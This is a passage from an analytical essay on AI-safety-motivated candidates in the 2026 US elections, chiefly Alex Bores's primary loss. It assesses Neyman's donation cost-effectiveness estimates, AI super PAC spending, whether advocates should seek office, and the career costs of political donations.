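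Leading the Future said little about its win. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores and praised "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on the scale of the one against Bores. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent money on 17 candidates during the cycle and opposed only Bores, so the network fell well short of its promise to oppose such candidates aggressively across the country.

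AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the November elections, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future's network made the largest general election bet, spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

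The 68 seats include few real tests of whether AI money could change a result. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of the losing Republicans would have lost even without AI money. The networks' wins are even weaker evidence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, pointed out that AI and crypto super PACs were undefeated in races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

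The campaigns provide even less evidence about deterrence. A super PAC network can lose most of its races and still frighten legislators who don't want to face millions of dollars of attack ads. The effect would be bills that are never introduced, which are hard to count. Some legislators were clearly not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his June race for the state Senate while criticising AI super PACs, and promised to continue. In New York, Gounardes introduced a stronger version of the RAISE Act in October. But both already cared about the issue, and the threat was aimed at legislators who were less committed.

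A cautious politician could also conclude from the Manhattan race that it is safer to support AI safety bills than to lead on them. Bores led on AI safety, faced $8 million in attack spending and lost. Lasher co-sponsored the same bill, let Bores take the lead and won without either network spending much on him. If many politicians did the same, AI safety bills would have plenty of votes but few sponsors willing to fight for them.

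### After the loss

Bores gave up the chance to seek another Assembly term when he ran for Congress, and his current term ends at the start of 2027. He will then no longer have a vote, a claim on the leadership's goodwill or a place in negotiations with the governor. He can keep campaigning on AI through Who Decides, a nonprofit he founded in September 2026, and his race made him much better known than most state legislators.

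The campaign's drawbacks include that loss as well as the $19 million. Wiener also risked less, because term limits would have forced him out of the state Senate in 2028 anyway. His win suggests that a legislator can work on AI safety for years and still reach Congress by being known for much more than that. Bores came close with a far shorter record, but both sides had so much money and publicity that his 35 percent is weak evidence of how a similar candidate would do in an ordinary race.

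## Estimates and arguments about whether running is worth it

Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* gives the most detailed estimate of what a donation to an AI safety candidate can achieve. Neyman published it on 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his run. He thought Bores had a 20 percent chance of winning and urged readers to give the legal maximum that day.

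### What a donation could buy

An extra vote matters only if it changes the winner, so Neyman started with the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. He expected about 35 percent of the vote for Lasher, 25 for Bores and 15 for Erik Bottcher, a city council member, but he thought the winning margin could easily be anything from zero to 30 points. If every margin in that range is equally likely, the chance of a margin under one point is 1 in 30. Neyman multiplied this by two thirds, the chance that Bores would finish in the top two, and by a half, the chance that he would then lose, which gives 1 in 90, or 1.1 percent. A simulation that drew random vote shares around his guesses gave 1.45 percent. Recent primaries in the district had drawn about 90,000 voters, so 1,000 votes is slightly more than a point, and he settled on 1.6 percent.

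To estimate the cost of a vote, he used a rule of thumb that a campaign in a primary without much press coverage gains one vote for every extra $100 it spends on ads and flyers. He admitted that he had no good source for this and had based it on intuition and on numbers that experts mention casually. He tripled the figure for New York, where advertising is expensive and the race would be well funded. At $300 each, 1,000 votes would cost $300,000 and change the result 1.6 percent of the time, or about $190,000 for each percentage point added to the chance of winning.

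Neyman made two adjustments to this figure. Early money is worth more, because unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who look strong, and a big first day may keep rivals out of the race. Political operatives told him it was worth two to four times as much as late money. Since operatives have a reason to exaggerate, he multiplied by only 2 for the rest of 2025 and by 2.5 for launch day, which brought the launch-day price down to about $75,000. He then raised it by about a tenth, because a strong start might provoke Leading the Future into spending more against Bores. That gave his final figure of $85,000. (He once gives the price before these adjustments as $210,000, which doesn't fit the rest of his sums. It is probably the $190,000 with the increase for opposition spending already included.)

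At $85,000 per percentage point, the maximum donation of $7,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 points, or 1 in 1,200. The campaign had to hold half of that money for the general election, and would have to return that half if Bores lost the primary. Neyman still recommended giving the full amount because it would make the early fundraising totals look stronger.

### How well the estimate holds up

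A few weeks later, Michael Dickens's *Epistemic Spot Check* (2025) redid the calculation, replacing most of the single numbers with ranges. Neyman had given a 50% chance that the true price was between $40,000 and $170,000, and Dickens's equivalent range was $36,000 to $380,000. Dickens kept Neyman's structure and most of his central values, so the replication shows how uncertain the figure is but does not independently confirm it.

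Dickens thought the cost of a vote was by far the weakest input, and his range for it spanned a factor of ten. He found two usable numbers in fifteen minutes of searching. Bombardini and Trebbi's *Votes or Money?* (2007) estimated $145 per vote, but for general elections between 1990 and 2000. The other came from field experiments by Alan Gerber, which J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?* summarises. Between 1999 and 2002, Gerber worked with candidates in five races to send mailings to randomly chosen households or wards. A challenger for mayor in Connecticut gained one vote of margin for every twelve households that got mail. If the mailings cost $3 per household, that is $36 a vote.

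Dickens found this implausibly low, and it surely doesn't apply to a Manhattan race where voters were already seeing a great many ads. Mailings also didn't help incumbents in three of the other races. They did help an incumbent in a congressional primary, where voters can't choose by party, which gives Neyman's approach some support.

The evidence on early money is mixed. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* applied Bonica's 2017 study of contested primaries to Flynn's race. Flynn's side had about 90 percent of the money, which implies roughly an 85 percent chance of winning on Bonica's curve, but he lost heavily. The paper suggests that a little seed money makes a candidate viable and that large sums add much less. If so, Neyman was right to value early donations more highly, but his price per vote holds only for a campaign that is still fairly short of money.

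Neyman's estimate of the odds of a close finish looks reasonable. *Gears for political races* (2026), by a volunteer for Bores, reports that about 2 percent of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer. Neyman's simple model implies a chance of less than 0.4 percent for Manhattan. Many primaries have far fewer voters, which makes tiny margins more common, but the comparison gives no reason to think he exaggerated.

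Betting-market traders were more pessimistic than Neyman about Bores. A month after the launch, traders on Kalshi gave him a 10.5 percent chance of winning, though they had bet only $48,000 in total. One observer used the market to estimate that each percentage point cost $120,000, apparently by dividing the $1.2 million Bores had raised by his odds. This is close to Neyman's figure, but the similarity means little because the calculation assumes Bores would have had no chance without donations. By April, Neyman's estimate and the market odds were both 30 percent.

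By then Neyman thought a donation would help much less. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, he estimated that $3,500 would buy about five votes, down from twelve, and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 points. This implies a price of roughly $320,000 a point, almost four times the launch-day figure. The race looked closer than he had expected, which made a donation about 1.5 times as valuable, but heavy spending by everyone had cut its value by a factor of 2.5. Donations also no longer had the effect on endorsements that early money had. He guessed that volunteers could win a vote with five to ten hours of canvassing or phone calls, and recommended this over donating for anyone who valued their time at under $100 an hour.

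Bores lost by about four points, or roughly 3,600 votes if turnout was typical. At Neyman's April rate, about 720 more donations of $3,500, totaling $2.5 million, would have closed the gap. That total seems too low for a race in which outside groups had already spent $19 million on Bores's side, even though the other side spent almost as much.

Neyman guessed that a dollar given to a super PAC was worth about a quarter as much as a dollar donated early and directly to a campaign. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that a campaign can spend direct donations on staff, rallies and its own message, while a super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs. According to *Gears for political races*, the Bores campaign's best volunteer lost an hour and a half a day because the campaign had not paid for parking near his apartment. *Coming around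 to political donations* adds that rich donors face the same legal limit on direct donations as everyone else, so they can't simply replace small donors.

### What a win would be worth

In the second half of his case, Neyman multiplied four numbers to estimate how much a Bores victory would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. He thought this risk would be about 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He attributed 10 percent of the government's influence on this risk to Congress, and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He then doubled the result, because perhaps half of Bores's impact would come through other routes, such as a cabinet post.

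5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

All four numbers are guesses, and Dickens did not try to check them. The 2 percent is already generous, since an equal share for each of the 535 members would be about 0.19 percent. Neyman was in effect counting Bores as eleven average members, which is possible on an issue few members know well but a lot to expect from a newcomer. The doubling relies heavily on promotions that Neyman considered unlikely. He gave Bores, if elected, a 4 percent chance of becoming a senator and the same chance of getting a cabinet-level job.

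A commenter on Dickens's post combined the two halves and estimated a cost of $4 million to $5 million for each 0.01-point cut in existential risk. The commenter had seen $100 million suggested as the most a good bet should cost. Neyman's estimate seems to put the cost well under that limit, but if each of his first three factors is three times too high, their product is 27 times too high and the cost is about $115 million.

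The calculation also leaves out Bores's rival, although donors are paying for the difference between the two candidates. If Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, proves half as useful on AI as Bores would have been, the 1 in 5,000 falls to 1 in 10,000. A commenter on *Gears for political races* objected more generally that cheap votes in close races are worth little unless the outcome matters, and that the post had hardly argued that it does.

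Neyman's partial answer was that Bores might be the only member of Congress to make AI safety a priority, and a colleague who merely votes the right way is no substitute for a determined sponsor. But then the estimate depends on how determined the candidate is, which donors can't easily observe. *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, by a donor to Flynn, describes people remarking in the FTX years that you only had to say you cared about the right causes to get free money. Bores had at least fought for a bill before asking these donors for anything.

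### The candidate's calculation

A donor pays for a small change in a candidate's odds, and the price of that change depends on the chance of a narrow loss. Neyman's 20 percent estimate of Bores's overall chance of winning isn't part of that calculation. For someone deciding whether to run, the overall chance of winning is the most important number, because a candidate gives up years of other work for it.

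Neyman guessed that creating one additional career in AI governance, for example by training future congressional staff, costs $500,000 to $1 million. At $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, 100 points would notionally cost $8.5 million, enough for about ten such careers. He thought that having Bores in Congress was substantially better than ten of these careers, but maybe less than ten times better. That would make a seat worth roughly 10 to 100 marginal careers, which are those of people whom extra money would bring into the field, not those of its best people.

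| Chance of winning | Expected value of running, in marginal careers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 to 20 |
| 5% | 0.5 to 5 |
| 1% | 0.1 to 1 |

Running with a 20 percent chance of winning is worth more than an entire marginal career, and with a 1 percent chance it is worth one career at best. But a losing candidate gives up perhaps only two years. If the decisive period for AI lasts eight years, that is a quarter of the time that counts, so even a 1 percent chance might justify running.

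But anyone with a real chance of reaching Congress is probably better at policy work than a marginal recruit. If they are five times better, two years of their time are worth 1.25 marginal careers. Running is then not worth it at a 1 percent chance of winning, even with the highest estimate of the seat's value. It is a close call at 5 percent and still worth it at 20 percent.

These figures overstate the value of running for most potential candidates. They use the value of a seat held by Bores, who had already passed a safety law, and they leave out the years it takes to become a candidate with a 20 percent chance. A researcher who has never held office probably has much lower odds than Bores had, and Flynn's defeat suggests that money won't make up the difference.

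### Should the movement seek office at all?

Two months after Flynn lost, an effective altruist argued on the movement's forum that effective altruists should not seek political power directly. Only 14 of the 101 new representatives in the last full Congress had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. The Tea Party on the right and the Squad on the left had each sent newcomers to Congress but failed to achieve their central goals. Only about 3 percent of effective altruists were right-wing, and nearly all effective altruists lived in places where only a Democrat could win, so a movement that ran candidates would become a faction of the Democratic Party. Republican allies would then be harder to recruit, and rival candidates would have a reason to attack the movement.

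The alternative was to persuade officials already in power on issues that neither party was fighting over, where few people would bother to resist. This was good advice for pandemic prevention in 2022, but it is weaker for AI now because regulation faces organised resistance. *Only politics can prevent extinction* argues that opponents of AI regulation will take part in elections whether or not its supporters do, and Leading the Future has since proved this right. The worry about partisanship has held up better, since the two most prominent candidates of 2026 were both Democrats. The argument was also against a movement fielding many candidates, and explicitly not against individuals running for office.

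Jesse Richardson (2025), in *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, argued that AI safety advocates should enter politics before 2028 and suggested the 2026 midterms as practice. He expected transformative AI before 2033, which would make the 2028 presidential election unusually important, and he thought the first serious test of political support should not come when it has to succeed. Unlike ordinary politicians, AI safety advocates mostly didn't know who their base was, which voters might switch or which messages failed, and he doubted that they could work this out by reasoning alone.

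Advocates did get that practice, but the main lessons are still in dispute. Anton Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that nobody has "a very compelling story to tell about what happened" in the Manhattan primary. Campaign staff can learn a lot about organising volunteers and still be unsure why they lost. Advocates can also learn some of this by volunteering on someone else's campaign.

Seth Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026) argues for finding or persuading a presidential candidate by the end of 2027. A president can slow AI development without Congress, and Herd expects every candidate to sound cautious about AI by the general election, so the primaries are the time to choose a sincere one. One reply was that few voters rank AI among their top concerns. Another noted that prediction markets gave a small group of familiar names a combined chance of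 more than 80 percent of winning the presidency, which favours persuading one of them over launching an outsider. *Draft Moskovitz* proposes an outsider, Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who has long supported AI safety, arguing that even a losing campaign would bring the issue national attention. It might, but Flynn's campaign is a warning that voters may focus on the money when a candidate's support comes from a very rich man.

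A 2026 comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, sets a higher bar. It lists four conditions for a candidate to attract AI safety donors:

- The candidate is good on AI safety.
- The candidate has visible qualifications for the office.
- The race is winnable.
- The office is important, or could credibly lead to an important government role by about 2033.

The commenter thought few people would meet all four conditions. Newcomers who run for high office usually fail the second and third, and candidates for state legislatures usually fail the fourth, especially from 2028 on. The commenter also gave higher priority to helping powerful incumbents feel safe standing up to the AI industry than to recruiting new candidates.

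The first three conditions are sensible, but the fourth is too strict. State legislators have passed the strongest American AI safety laws so far, and Bores did so in his third year in office. Someone elected to a large state's legislature in 2028 could match that before 2033 without winning higher office. The commenter's position makes more sense if Congress overrides the state laws first. The preference for incumbents is also easier to defend, because a senior member already has a committee seat and relationships that would take a newcomer years to acquire.

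### Money that provokes a response

Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and many of them to spend heavily on politics. He worries that a few organisations will handle most of the money, because a visible cluster of AI safety groups is easy to attack and opponents can undo its work while spending a fraction as much. He would prefer many independent groups with different politics, so that a hawkish Republican and a left-wing populist could each find AI safety donors they were comfortable with.

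Leicht gives the example of a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in 2026. It would write the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, responded with an ad campaign against Trahan. Leicht says he liked the draft, and the group had a serious objection to overriding state laws. Even so, a legislator who wants safety rules and is willing to bargain for them may face attack ads from AI safety advocates as well as from the industry.

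The counterargument is that splitting money among several networks loses elections, because one large network can choose its races, build a reputation and match Leading the Future's spending. Leicht takes this seriously but replies that money helps most early on, when it helps politicians find a message on AI that they are willing to stand by. After that, it mostly pays for an ordinary election fight, and even $19 million did not get Bores elected. Leicht may be too pessimistic about the money, since Bores came close, but his advice suits a candidate who can find several kinds of early supporters without relying on one network.

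### The cost of a partisan record

Direct political donations in the United States are public and can keep the donor from getting a government job. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025) distinguishes about 2.4 million civil service jobs, which are supposed to be nonpartisan, from about 4,000 political appointments, for which administrations openly check loyalty. It estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20 percent harder to join the civil service under President Trump. Even tiny donations matter for appointments, and the paper gives a secondhand account of someone who missed a fairly important post because of an old $25 donation to Hillary Clinton. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* reports a similar problem with donations under $10, which barely help the candidate.

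It is unclear how often anyone checks a person's political donations. One commenter on Neyman's October post insisted that nobody does. Another called this irresponsible advice and said people in government had confirmed that the administration was illegally checking for support for Democrats. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reposted the piece on harm to careers, thought the good done by large donations strongly outweighed the personal downsides for almost everyone.

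Neyman suggested that potential donors to Bores multiply their chance of seeking a federal job by the good they would do in it, measured as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. Under his rule, technical researchers should give the maximum if the result is below 2 percent. For example, a technical researcher with a 10 percent chance of seeking such a job, who would do 3 percent as much good as Bores, gets 0.3 percent and should donate. Neyman set the limit at 1 percent for policy researchers because he expected donors to face more discrimination in policy jobs, and he thought the decision was often a close call for them.

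Running for office leaves a much more visible record than donating. A Democratic candidate can't plausibly seek an appointment from a Republican president soon afterwards, and may struggle to get a civil service job that involves AI policy, although the campaign could help under a Democratic president. This hurts AI policy specialists most, because their best alternative to running is often a federal job.
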